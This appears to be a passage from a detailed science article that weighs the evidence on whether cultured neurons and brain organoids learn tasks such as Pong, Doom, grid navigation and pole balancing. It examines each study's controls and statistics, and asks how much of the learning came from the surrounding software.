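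In both of these studies the tissue's output had no effect on what it received next. In a study published in PNAS in March 2026, a team at Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate fed the output back to the tissue. Tohoku University's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* describes rat cortical neurons grown in microscopic channels, which divided the network into modules and kept the cells from all firing together. To make the system generate a signal of a given shape, the team used FORCE learning, which continuously compares the output with the target and immediately corrects the readout's weights. The same system learned to produce sine waves with periods from 4 to 30 seconds. The team also produced triangular waves, square waves and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaotic motion.

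The neurons' activity became more orderly during training. A simpler explanation than learning by the neurons is that their input became more regular. Once the readout produced a regular wave, that wave returned to the culture as stimulation, which would make the neurons' activity more regular even if no synapse had changed. Under suitable conditions, the wave continued after the researchers stopped adjusting the readout, although they list stability after training as something to improve.

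Cai and colleagues made a bigger claim for the tissue in 2023 with Brainoware, an earlier system that used a brain organoid as the reservoir. In one task, the system had to distinguish speakers using recordings of Japanese vowels, and features of the sound determined which electrodes stimulated the organoid and how strongly. Accuracy rose to roughly 78% over about two days of training. When the team repeated the training with a drug that blocks synaptic plasticity, the improvement disappeared. Both versions had a trained readout, so the readout alone cannot easily explain the difference. This is better evidence of change in the tissue than anything in the three newer studies, which did not test for it. It isn't conclusive, because such drugs also interfere with other cell processes, and an organoid that responds less well for some other reason might also improve less.

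### Freezing one part at a time

The Brainoware control is one version of a more general test for finding out which part of a system learned. The tester holds each part fixed in turn and checks whether the score still improves.

| Held fixed | Free to change | What it means if the score still improves |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Tissue | The tissue changed in a way that helped |
| Tissue | Encoder and decoder | The software can improve without any learning by the tissue |
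| Encoder and decoder, with feedback unrelated to the score | Tissue | Stimulation or drift raised the score, and the tissue did not need to know how it was doing |

Kim and colleagues effectively ran the first of these tests when they fixed their readout. Accuracy fell, as expected if all the useful learning had happened in software.

Experimenters can only approximate freezing the tissue, either with a drug or by replacing it with a fixed model of its responses. They can also make the software too simple to solve the task on its own. In the navigation game, Zhou and colleagues sent the same pulses to every input electrode and placed the three output areas at equal distances from those electrodes, so nothing in the encoder or the layout indicated the correct move. They also ran the game with fluid containing no cells, and reanalysed their recordings with the decoder's areas swapped.

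To show that the tissue learned, an experimenter has to leave it connected and stop everything else from learning. Removing the tissue's signal to see whether performance collapses is a weaker test that is easily confused with this one. A collapse shows only that the system needs the tissue. Unplugging a game controller also makes the player's score collapse, even though the controller hasn't learned anything.

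### Who learned to play Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. Sean Cole, an outside programmer, had connected the game to the CL1 in about a week. About 200,000 human neurons controlled the character, which moved clumsily and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, called what the neurons did "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning". *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* (Hashemi, 2026) reported that researchers had taught the cells to play, though not very well.

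A lot of trainable software surrounded the cells. According to the DOOM Neuron documentation, the encoder is an artificial neural network that runs on a separate computer. It receives the screen image, the player's health, ammunition and position, and the positions of up to five enemies, and it sets the rate and strength of the pulses at eight electrodes. Ten times a second, the CL1 delivers the pulses and sends back eight spike counts, each from a different group of electrodes. The decoder multiplies these counts by a table of weights to get a score for each of 54 possible actions. A third network estimates the expected reward, and the training program uses these estimates.

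The decoder has only 8 × 54 = 432 weights. The encoder's image-processing layers alone have about 23,000 in one version of the code and about 370,000 in another.

Proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains all this software during play. It varies the pulses and makes those that lead to more reward than expected more likely in similar situations. If strong pulses at one electrode tend to produce spikes that make the character turn left, the encoder can learn to send those pulses whenever turning left would increase the reward. The encoder could learn this with any material that responded consistently, whether or not the material could learn. The signal may not even have to cross the network, because one of the eight counts comes from the electrodes that deliver the pulses and may include spikes that the pulses set off directly.

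The cells could have been learning as well, since they received feedback pulses that depended on the reward. In *doom-neuron*, the project's public code and notes, Cole disputes that the encoder did all the learning. He points out that cells are not static and that the same pulses produce different spikes at different points in training. But responses change over time in any culture, including one that is merely drifting, so this doesn't show that the changes helped.

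Cole's code includes two checks, one that replaces the spike counts with zeros and one that replaces them with random numbers. He reports that the system learned nothing in either case and concludes that the CL1 is doing the learning. But the decoder he says he used for the video has no constant term, so if every count is zero, every action gets a score of zero, whatever the weights are. The character then moves at random, and nothing the encoder does can affect it. With random numbers, the actions can't depend on what is happening in the game either. The system would therefore have learned nothing in either check even if the cells had only relayed signals.

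Coverage of the project also emphasized a warning in Cole's notes. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quoted his remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts to play the game by itself. In the notes, this remark is about an optional, more complex decoder, and Cole adds that random spikes from the simulator may have caused the problem. In the video, the decoder is less likely than the encoder to have been playing the game, because it had few weights and received only spike counts, while the encoder had far more capacity and direct access to the game.

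A follow-up article, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026), reports an attempt to repeat the checks. Across 451 episodes on a fast processor, the character passed a set reward threshold in 27% of episodes with the normal signal, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. It never killed an enemy. None of these runs used living cells, and Buntz acknowledges that they cannot show whether neurons learn. It isn't clear that they tested the relay either. Cole describes the simulator's spikes as random, so if the normal signal came from that simulator, none of the three signals contained information about the game. The gap between 27% and 7% would then need another explanation, such as the larger simulated spike counts.

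The most relevant evidence is a single sentence in Cole's notes, where he reports that the reward still improved during testing after he froze the encoder. He gives no figures, mentions no comparison group, and doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder, which the code leaves free to learn by default. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* takes the opposite view, that a reinforcement learning algorithm learned to control the game by passing stimulation through the cells. The design makes this the simpler explanation, but nobody has ruled out that the cells contributed.

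A fairly easy experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train the whole system on a living culture, then freeze both the encoder and the decoder while the culture keeps playing. The feedback would match the culture's results in some sessions and come in shuffled order in others. If the score rises only when the feedback matches, the cells are learning. The code already includes a setting that freezes the decoder.

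## Training cultures by feedback

A culture has no natural signal that reaches its synapses when it does well at a task, so experimenters have to supply one. They nearly always use electrical pulses and have tried several rules for when to send them.

### Stopping the pulses after a success

In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom trained cultures of rat cortical neurons by taking stimulation away. They sent slow, regular pulses to one site and picked a group of neurons elsewhere as the output. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (2017) describes a repeated cycle in which the experimenter stimulates the network until the output neurons respond strongly enough within 50 milliseconds of a pulse, and then stops. At first the response seldom came in time, but after several cycles it came quickly and reliably. Researchers often score this kind of training by the share of ten pulses that produce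 the desired response, as *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts* (2022) explains.

According to Marom, removing a stimulus can teach a network because stimulation keeps changing the connections, and stopping it leaves the network in whatever state it has reached. If the pulses stop only when the response is good, the network should tend to stay in states that produce good responses.

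*Learning by stimulation avoidance* proposes a more specific mechanism based on the spike-timing rule. Suppose a pulse makes an input neuron fire, and an output neuron fires 10 milliseconds later. With the constants used earlier, the synapse between them gains about 0.006. If another pulse makes the input neuron fire 10 milliseconds after that, the synapse loses that gain. But if the output neuron's spike stops the pulses, the synapse keeps it. This works in theory for rapid pulses. Shahaf and Marom's pulses were a second or more apart, far too long for the rule to have a noticeable effect, so ongoing activity inside the network would have to span the interval.

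Other laboratories found the experiment difficult to repeat. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) describes another attempt, in which the desired response improved significantly on average, although training seemed to fail in some experiments. Training always changed the network's connections much more than a similar period of random stimulation or no stimulation did, so drift alone cannot explain the changes. Because the connections changed even when training seemed to fail, changing a culture appears to be easier than changing it in a chosen direction. Even when this training works, it strengthens only one response to one input.

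### Choosing pulses that have helped before

In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008), Chao, Bakkum and Potter developed a method intended to teach several responses at once. They used a simulated network of 1,000 neurons and 50,000 synapses, in which the excitatory neurons followed the spike-timing rule. The network steered a simulated animal around a circular area. The goal was to reach a small circle in the middle and stay there.

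Every five seconds, the software sent the network a short sequence of pulses that depended on which quarter of the area the animal was in. The animal then moved in a direction that depended on where on the electrode array the resulting spikes were concentrated. If it moved inward, the network received random background pulses, which had kept synapses stable in earlier simulations. If it moved outward, the network received training pulses, which consisted of repeated stimulation at two electrodes with a fixed delay between them. There were 60 choices for the second electrode and 11 for the delay, giving 660 possible patterns for each quarter.

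Nobody could predict which patterns would help, so the software picked them at random from a list. Each pattern started with a 1 in 660 chance. When a pattern improved the animal's movement, the software added another copy of it to the list, which raised its chance to 2 in 661. When a pattern made the movement worse, the software removed a copy, unless only one was left.

The researchers first calibrated the decoder so that the network's untrained responses moved the animal towards the middle on average, so good steering at that stage was not evidence of learning. As a better test, they changed how the animal's location determined the pulses, and the network relearned the task. This required a variety of training patterns, which the software had to choose according to their past results. Yaron and colleagues recount that, in the same year, Bakkum, Chao and Potter applied these principles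 to living cultures and trained them in goal-directed behaviour.

With this rule, both the network and the software learn, and the software does so by building up a list of patterns that work. The list can go out of date. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (2023) points out that a pattern's effect on a living network varies over time, so experimenters have to keep measuring it during the experiment.

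### DishBrain

The best-known feedback rule needs no such list. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DishBrain, a system in which a culture controls the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Cortical Labs led the work several years before it sold the CL1.

Some cultures contained about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others about a million human cells grown from stem cells. Each culture sat on an array of 26,400 electrodes, and the system could record from 1,024 of them at a time. Eight electrodes delivered pulses that encoded the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated how close it was, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. Every 10 milliseconds, the software compared the activity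 in two output areas and moved the paddle up or down accordingly. It corrected for uneven activity between the areas but used no trained weights.

After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received pulses at twice the voltage for four seconds, at random times and on random electrodes. Stimulation then stopped for four seconds before the ball restarted in a random direction.

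An early version of the system could count its own pulses as spikes. Kagan and colleagues noticed this during pilot tests and changed the software to ignore the output areas while it was sending a pulse. They also divided the output areas so that pulses spreading through the fluid would be less likely to move the paddle the right way.

The main experiment compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15. It included 101 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 sessions with 11 human cultures. The controls were 80 sessions with fluid and no cells, 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no pulses, and 38 in which random noise from a computer moved it. The score was the average number of hits before a miss.

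Only the living cultures that received information and feedback improved. By the later period, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than every control group. They also missed fewer opening balls than before and had more rallies of over three hits. More paddle movement cannot explain the improvement, because the paddle moved most in the computer-noise sessions, which did no better than the other controls. Human kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, didn't improve either.

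Kagan and colleagues report test statistics in their text but no average rally lengths. A rough effect size is still possible. For a comparison of the same sessions at two times, the t statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average improvement, s is the standard deviation of that improvement across sessions, and n is the number of sessions. The mouse cultures had t = 6.15 over 101 sessions, which gives an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations. The human cultures had t = 10.44 over 138 sessions, which gives about 0.9. These effects are moderate to large compared with the variation between sessions, but they don't show whether the cultures played well.

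Two things make the results look stronger than they are. The reported p-value for the human cultures is about 4 in 10 billion billion. Eleven independent data points could not give such a small p-value with that t statistic, so the test must have counted sessions as independent, even though many came from the same culture. The human cultures also began significantly worse than the fluid and the computer noise, so part of their improvement only brought them level with these controls. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells might have been exploring at first, but an initial disturbance from the pulses could also explain the poor start.

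By the end, the human cultures performed slightly better than the mouse cultures, and the researchers call this preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. The comparison is weak because the researchers prepared the two kinds of cells differently, and the human cultures needed about 80 days to mature while the mouse cultures needed about 10.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual feedback, and others received one of two alternatives. In the silent version, a hit produced no special pulses, and a miss led to a pause without pulses and then a restart. In the no-feedback version, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, while the culture kept receiving pulses about the ball's position. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during a session. The silent group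 also outperformed the no-feedback group later in the session, by a smaller margin.

This is the most informative part of the study, because it shows that information about the ball was not enough. However, the groups also differed in the number, strength and timing of the pulses they received. A culture might have improved because the extra pulses made it more responsive, even if their timing had nothing to do with hits and misses. Experimenters could test this by giving a culture the feedback recorded from another culture's game. Kagan and colleagues didn't run this control, though they list stimulation decoupled from the game as future work.

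Whatever the cultures gained didn't reliably last from one day to the next. The researchers write that the cultures appeared to relearn in each new session.

### Why random pulses might teach

Kagan and colleagues chose their feedback rule because of neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. According to this theory, any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings acts to avoid surprising inputs. The surprise of an input o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model assigns to o. An input with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and less likely inputs have higher surprise.

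A system usually can't calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the input. The theory therefore uses a quantity that is always at least as large, called variational free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]$$

The second term measures the gap between the system's current estimate of the causes, q(s), and the best possible estimate given the input, p(s|o). This gap is never negative. The system can reduce F by improving its estimate or by acting to make its inputs easier to predict. In DishBrain, the culture receives random pulses when it misses the ball and regular pulses when it hits it. A culture that reduced its free energy should therefore come to hit the ball, even though nothing in the dish represents winning.

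To test this, the researchers measured how unpredictable the cultures' own spikes were. In each group of electrodes, they estimated the probability p that a short interval would contain a spike, and calculated its entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is about 0.47 when p is 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses, as the researchers had predicted. But entropy can also rise because quiet neurons fire more often, as they naturally would after four seconds of strong pulses. The researchers allowed for this by dividing entropy by the number of spikes, and the result still rose after the random pulses.

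The silent group is a bigger problem for the theory, because entropy rose more after a silent pause than after random pulses, yet the silent group didn't improve. Kagan and colleagues answer that entropy inside the culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that a random restart after a pause is less unpredictable than random pulses followed by a random restart. They call the results supportive but not conclusive. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test with recordings from the tissue.

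The researchers also mention a simpler explanation. Fast, regular pulses could strengthen or stabilise the synapses that were active just before a hit, and random pulses could disrupt those active before a miss. Firing patterns that led to hits would then survive, while those that led to misses would be more likely to change. This explanation requires neither an internal model of the game nor a tendency to avoid surprise. A commentary from The NESS (2022) similarly argues that regular pulses reinforced random firing that happened to move the paddle the right way.

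The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the pulses after a hit and after a miss differed in voltage, rate and duration as well as predictability. A cleaner test would follow every miss with the same strong pulses in a fixed order. If cultures learned just as well from these, randomness would not explain the learning. If they learned only from random pulses, the free-energy account would have much better support.

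### The dispute over "sentience", and a gel that improved at Pong

The title of the DishBrain paper claims that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition they take from earlier work by Friston and others. Most people use the word to mean the capacity to feel. A culture could meet the paper's definition without feeling anything, and the experiments didn't test for feeling.

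Thirty researchers objected to the DishBrain paper in the journal that had published it. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) set out to explain why many scientists had reacted negatively to the work, which had also received positive press coverage. The DishBrain team replied that they agreed that communication should be accurate, had taken care not to oversell the work and had made no claims about treatments or cures. They also invited other scientists to help agree on standard definitions. That would help future papers, but it doesn't justify putting a word as ambiguous as "sentience" in a title.

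The dispute is mainly about what to call the result and does not settle whether the cultures improved because of the feedback. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones separated the two questions in a comment that the Science Media Centre (2022) published when the paper appeared. She called the work "super cool" and unsurprising, since neurons in the brain also adapt to their input, and described what the cultures did as simple circuit responses.

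A more direct problem is that a material without neurons or synapses can also improve at Pong. In 2024 Vincent Strong, William Holderbaum and Yoshikatsu Hayashi of the University of Reading connected a hydrogel, a soft material full of water and mobile ions, to a similar version of the game. Electrodes stimulated the gel according to the ball's position, and the movement of ions through the gel controlled the paddle. The gel's accuracy improved by up to about 10% with play. The gel changes faster under stimulation than it recovers afterwards, so the ball's past positions leave a physical trace that affects the next response.

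An improving Pong score is therefore not enough to show that neurons have learned in the way an animal does. DishBrain's control with fluid and no cells doesn't resolve this problem, because plain fluid lacks the gel's slow recovery. The no-feedback group is a better control. Its cultures received the same kind of information about the ball, so they should have improved too if a lingering trace of the ball's positions explained the improvement, but they didn't. The gel shows why a control group needs something that can change during play, though it doesn't refute DishBrain.

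### What an equal number of interactions measures

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), by several of the DishBrain researchers, compares data from mouse and human cultures with results from three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms trained on a simplified Pong. When the algorithms got only as much experience as a culture could have in real time, the cultures did better on several measures of play. The researchers concluded that the cultures were more sample-efficient, meaning they improved more from the same amount of experience.

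Sample efficiency is useful to know when experience is hard to gather, as it is for a robot that can break. It does not measure how good a learner eventually becomes. It also does not measure how fast a learner gains experience, since a computer can play thousands of simulated games in the time a culture plays one.

The algorithm also starts with random weights, while the culture has had weeks to develop and its designers have chosen electrodes, pulse rates and output areas that suit it. One interaction can give the two learners different amounts of information. The algorithm receives a few numbers at each step, while the culture receives a series of pulses and then feedback that may last for seconds. And deep reinforcement learning is a weak baseline over such a short period, because developers designed it for large problems with plenty of data.

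### A search through 1,296 settings

Zhou and colleagues have since run a much larger experiment, with 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of play. They used the navigation game described earlier, in which the player looks for food on a six-by-six grid. The encoder and decoder stay fixed during each trial, so the software can't learn the game for the tissue, as it may have done in the Doom demonstration.

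They varied six properties of the stimulation and timing, such as the highest pulse rate and the length of each pulse. Two had four possible values and the other four had three, which makes 4² × 3⁴ = 1,296 combinations. In the first stage, the team tested these settings on 16 cultures in games of 30 steps. They used the results to choose 64 settings for the second stage, and repeated each four times. Of the ten new cultures in the second stage, five played 150 steps without a break and five played five episodes of 30 steps with two minutes of rest in between. Twelve of the 64 settings gave consistent improvement over the baselines.

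The feedback followed the DishBrain idea, but the signals for success and failure differed in fewer ways. Regular bursts and random pulses had the same duration and strength but differed in rate and predictability.

With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a deep Q-network in the continuous game and 1.25 times as much in the five-episode game. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. It had the same number of steps as the cultures, and the researchers also tuned it, trying about 9,500 versions of its settings.

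These ratios understate how much the network gained from more experience. It needed at least 20 episodes to match the score the cultures reached after five, and after 1,000 it reached about 75% of the maximum reward. A computer can run 20 episodes of 30 steps in very little time. With the 12 best settings, a culture needs two to four seconds to receive each sensor reading and twice as long for feedback, so its five episodes, or 150 steps, take 15 to 30 minutes, not counting rests.

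A deep Q-network is also more complicated than the task requires. The game has three sensor readings and three moves, so a much simpler program could learn it by keeping nine numbers, one for each combination of reading and move. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because they consider them unable to capture the complex learning of biological and artificial networks. The nine-number program would still show better how hard the game is, and it might well have beaten both.

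### Did the cultures learn to navigate?

Zhou and colleagues tested for learning by measuring how often a culture's move matched the sensor reading in each of the five episodes. They take 33% as chance level.

| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
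| Fluid with no cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Best 1%, with the output areas reassigned | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

In the best 1%, nearly all of the improvement came in the fifth episode, since the match rate in the fourth was no higher than in the first. The best 10% improved less but more steadily. Most of the gain came from moving forward at the right moments. The food appeared in the same places in every episode, and the researchers don't report testing other layouts, so it isn't known whether the cultures would have done as well with them.

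The control without cells shows that the electronics and fluid could not produce the result on their own. The other control seems stronger than it is. The researchers took the recordings from the best 1% and assigned the three output areas to the three moves in each of the five wrong ways. The improvement disappeared on average, which they take as evidence that it depended on the correct layout. But this had to happen. For any recorded move, exactly two of the six possible assignments match the sensor reading, so the six match rates always add up to 200%. If the correct assignment scores 53%, the other five must average

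$$\frac{200\%-53\%}{5}\approx 29\%$$

This is the figure in the table. Whenever the true score rises, whether through learning or luck, the average of the others has to fall, so the control adds no independent evidence of learning.

Luck is a concern because the researchers picked the best and worst groups by their scores. Suppose no culture learned anything and each one's behaviour drifted during a session, some towards better play and others towards worse. Those that drifted towards better play would tend to have the highest total scores, and those that drifted towards worse play the lowest. The best group would then show a rise and the worst group a fall, as in the table. Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall in the worst group as real biological change that didn't suit the task. That may be right, but drift would also fit that description.

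The two-stage design offers some protection. The second stage used new cultures with a different mix of cells and a better arrangement of electrodes, so the shortlisted settings had to work under new conditions. The 12 best settings also share most of their values, whereas luck alone might have scattered them across the range searched. This pattern would be less reassuring if the team selected values instead of individual settings. But the team used the second stage both to choose the best settings and to report their results. Zhou and colleagues say that learning was reproduced in different cultures, but do not give separate figures for the final 12 in a fresh round. The most convincing result would come from choosing the 12 settings in advance, running them on new cultures and reporting every session.

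As in DishBrain, the living cultures also lacked a control with unrelated feedback, such as feedback from another culture's game. The team compared them with simulated spikes, recordings of spontaneous activity and fluid. The cultures scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as the recordings, but a recording can't respond to the sensor, so a culture could outscore it without learning.

Any improvement in the cultures may not have come only from the current session. The two-minute rest between episodes was no longer than the rest between trials with different settings, so effects of one trial could have carried over into the next. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, though they varied the order of the settings so that none would benefit consistently. They also avoid calling the delayed improvement memory, because their framework doesn't formally define memory. This caution makes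 sense, since the cultures might have become more excitable after repeated stimulation, and the team didn't test whether the improvement lasted a day.

Everyone on the paper worked at Cortical Labs or the Honda Research Institute Europe. Cortical Labs would benefit if CL1 customers believed that the cells learn. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers disclose several of the weaknesses themselves, but it is important that outside groups repeat the work. The researchers promise to release the data and code soon.

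The closest outside test so far is less encouraging. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, a group at Dresden University of Technology tried DishBrain's feedback rule on a CL1 through the Cortical Cloud. The task was to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The group first trained a decoder on the culture's responses, then held it constant and added feedback, so accuracy should have risen if the feedback had taught the culture.

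Accuracy rose with one of the five combinations of encoder and decoder, from 91.9% to 95.6%, and fell with the other four. The largest fall was from 85.9% to 62.1%, where guessing would score 50%. The feedback may have disturbed the culture, or the culture's responses may have drifted away from those the group used to train the decoder. All the sessions used a single culture, and the figures come from the best session for each combination. The combination that improved had 55 sessions, while the others had between one and seven, so its best session was much more likely to score well by chance. The group reports no sessions with shuffled feedback, so the rise of 3.7 points can't confidently be credited to the feedback.

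## Organoids trained to balance a pole, and how long the learning lasts

Most experiments that train cultures by feedback measure improvement during a session and provide little data on what happens afterwards. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained organoids to balance a simulated pole and also tested them after a rest. The organoids got better at the task during training but lost the improvement after resting for 45 minutes. The paper, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, first appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and then in *Cell Reports* in February 2026.

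### Choosing the neurons

The researchers grew the organoids from mouse embryonic stem cells, using a protocol that makes them resemble developing cortex. On day 25 they placed each one on a dense electrode array, which could record from up to 1,024 sites at once and stimulate up to 32.

Each experiment began with a map of the organoid's wiring. Software recorded spontaneous activity and chose up to 32 sites where it could reliably detect a neuron. It then sent 50 pulses to each site, two a second, and counted how often the neuron at each other site fired within 10 milliseconds of a pulse. If a neuron fired after 40 of the 50 pulses, the connection scored 0.8. A response that fast suggests a fairly direct route between the two neurons.

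The experimenters used this map to choose two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs with strong, fast connections. They avoided inputs that tended to set off bursts across the whole organoid. They also set aside a separate group of up to 15 neurons to receive training pulses.

The pole stands on a cart that can move left or right. If the pole tilts more than 16 degrees, the attempt (an episode) is over. The encoder turns the angle θ into a pulse rate for each input neuron:

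$$f = \big[7\,(0.15 \pm \sin\theta)\big]^2$$

One neuron's rate uses the plus sign and the other's the minus sign. When the pole is upright, both receive about 1.1 pulses a second. At 16 degrees, one receives about 8.9 and the other about 0.8. The preprint puts the 7 outside the square, which would make every rate a seventh of the reported value. The decoder counts spikes from the two output neurons every 200 or 300 milliseconds, smooths the counts and turns the difference between them into a push on the cart. Neither the encoder nor the decoder has trained weights.

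Performance depended heavily on which neurons the researchers chose. Across 30 experiments, the strength of the fast connections accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance. If the pole never stayed up for 10 seconds in the first training cycle, the researchers chose different neurons. So an organoid's success came partly from wiring that already suited the task, and from the researchers finding that wiring.

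### Coaching by score

A training cycle usually lasted 15 minutes, followed by 45 minutes of rest. The organoid received no training pulses while it was balancing the pole. After each episode, the software compared the average balancing time over the last five episodes with the average over the last 20. If the five-episode average was lower, the software could send a training signal lasting 300 milliseconds. For example, if the 20-episode average was 15 seconds, a five-episode average of 12 seconds could trigger the signal.

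The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the organoid never received training pulses. In another, the pulses went to five training neurons chosen at random. In the adaptive condition, they went to a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning program, which stored an estimated value V for each option and updated it after every episode:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + 0.3\,(R - V)\,E$$

R is how long the pole stayed up. E measures how recently the program used the option. It is 1 for an option just used for the first time, then falls to 0.3 after one more episode and 0.09 after two. The chance of choosing an option is its value divided by the sum of all the values.

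Suppose there are two options, each with a value of 20. The program uses the first one, and the next episode scores 40. The first option's value rises to 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 26, and its chance of being chosen next rises from 50% to 26/46, or about 57%. Chao and colleagues' simulated animal learned from a similar record of which pulses had helped.

The program doesn't receive the pole's angle, so its pulses can't indicate which way the pole fell or what the organoid should have done. The program can only learn that balancing tended to improve after certain pulses. Ash Robbins, who led the study, compares it to a coach who tells the organoid, "you're doing it wrong, tweak it a little bit in this way", but that overstates how specific the feedback is.

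The coaching program does nothing during an episode, so it can't balance the pole itself. If the organoids balanced better because of the coaching, something in the tissue must have changed. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than the Doom demonstration, in which a trained encoder could have played the game by itself.

### What the 46% measures

The preprint covers 16 organoids, 38 experiments and more than 125 hours of recorded activity. Robbins and colleagues called a cycle proficient if the organoid's better episodes lasted longer than expected by chance. The numbers of proficient cycles below are calculated from the published percentages.

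| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

Reports on the journal version give nearly the same results. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* lists 2.3%, 4.4% and 46%, and UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* gives 4.5% for random pulses and 46% for continuous adaptive training. Neither includes the preprint's 22.8%. The difference between 45.4% and 46% could be a single cycle, since 65 out of 141 is 46.1%.

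The number of organoids is less certain. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, 2025), the public release of the data, lists 19 organoids instead of 16. Its 432 cycles match the total of the preprint's four groups, so the difference may come from how the team counted organoids.

The 46% that UC Santa Cruz calls a "winning" rate is the share of training cycles that counted as proficient, not the share of attempts in which the organoids kept the pole up. A cycle was proficient if the 90th percentile of its episode lengths was above 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from the best simulated random controller. In a cycle of 60 episodes, about six would have to last longer than 20.5 seconds, and the rest could be short.

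Some organoids did much better than the threshold. In one experiment, balancing time rose from about 10 seconds to more than 60 in several of the adaptive cycles. One proficient organoid's pushes showed no clear relationship to the pole's angle early in a cycle. By the end, they roughly followed a smooth S-shaped curve centred on the upright position, as a useful control rule would.

Alternating the conditions within an experiment was a good design because it compared each organoid with itself. Adaptive training did significantly better than either random pulses or no pulses. But the random pulses went to five neurons and the adaptive pulses to two, so the conditions differed in more than how the software chose the neurons. Pulses to randomly chosen pairs would have been a fairer comparison. The statistical test also treated cycles as independent, although many came from the same organoid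 and performance went through good and bad spells lasting several hours. The reported p-values are therefore probably too small, but 21 proficient cycles out of 92 against 3 out of 68 is still a large difference.

AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) quotes Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, who says that the organoids have no dopamine, body or goals, and concludes that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue. The experiment supports part of this, since the tissue did change in a useful direction. But the coaching program kept track of success and chose pulses accordingly, which the dopamine system partly does in an animal.

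### Back to baseline

According to UC Santa Cruz, an organoid's performance dropped back to baseline after the 45-minute rest. Robbins describes the result as "short-term learning". This loss matters more for continual learning than the 46% figure, because an organoid that has to start again every hour can't build up skills.

We can express retention as the share of the improvement that is left:

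$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{after rest}} - S_{\text{before training}}}{S_{\text{end of training}} - S_{\text{before training}}}$$

S is the balancing time. If an organoid improves from 10 seconds to 60 and manages 20 after a rest, it has kept 10 of the 50 seconds it gained, so its retention is 20%. If it manages only 10 after the rest, its retention is zero. UC Santa Cruz gives no retention figure. Its account says that the organoids forgot "most" of what they had learned, which implies some retention, but also that they returned to baseline, which implies none.

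A single rest length also can't show how fast the skill faded. If the loss was exponential and no more than 10% of the skill was left after 45 minutes, its half-life was at most 14 minutes. But the skill could also have lasted half an hour and then collapsed. Tests after rests of 5, 10 and 20 minutes would distinguish these possibilities. The released data include performance in each cycle, so other researchers could at least compare the last few episodes before each rest with the first few after it.

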